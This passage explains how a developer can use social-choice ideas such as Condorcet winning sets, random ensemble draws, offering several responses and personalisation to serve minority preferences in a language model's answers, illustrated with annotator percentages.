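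A Condorcet winning set can still leave out a large minority. When 60% prefer X to Y, {X} qualifies by itself. In the example with three wordings, {x1, x2} qualifies because only 40% prefer Y to both, and only 40% prefer x3 to both. A developer can protect smaller groups by lowering the threshold. If fewer than 30% of people may prefer any one outside response to every response in the set, every acceptable set in this example must include Y. By the same formula, some set of eleven responses always meets the 30% threshold. A developer could reasonably review eleven responses, but that is too many to show a user.

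### Varying the answer, offering several or personalising

Shapira and colleagues suggest two ways to use an ensemble, which serve a minority differently. The system can draw one policy at random for each answer, or it can present several good responses when people have legitimate reasons to disagree.

Random variation keeps a view from disappearing across many conversations, which matters if a model's answers influence public debate. But a user who asks once gets one answer. In the basic-income example, drawing answers in proportion to the groups gives 34% of annotators their favourite on average, as does the maximal lottery. Always giving y1 would give 40% their favourite. Members of group B get their favourite 32% of the time under the proportional rule and 20% under the maximal lottery. When they get something else, they aren't told that another answer was available. A user who asks twice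 may also get contradictory advice.

Offering several responses lets people choose for themselves. Showing y1 and y2 gives 72% of annotators their favourite, and adding y3 gives everyone theirs. Users also learn that people disagree, without having to repeat the question. However, the reply is longer, which not everyone wants. If the developer merges the options into a single text, the result may resemble y1, the survey of both sides, which 60% of annotators like less than the blunt verdict in y3. Annotators should therefore treat the combined reply as another option and compare it with the individual responses.

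Personalisation can give every user their favourite in a single short answer if the system knows what they want. For X and Y, a system that guesses correctly for 90% of users on each side serves the minority as well as the majority. It satisfies more people than always giving X if more than 60% of its guesses are correct. But a guess based on someone's country or writing style may apply a stereotype, and people who only receive answers they already agree with may never encounter the other view. Asking users whether they want a survey or a verdict avoids guessing. This works well when they differ over format, as in the basic-income example, but less well when they disagree about facts, because a user's preference for a false answer is not a good reason to give it.
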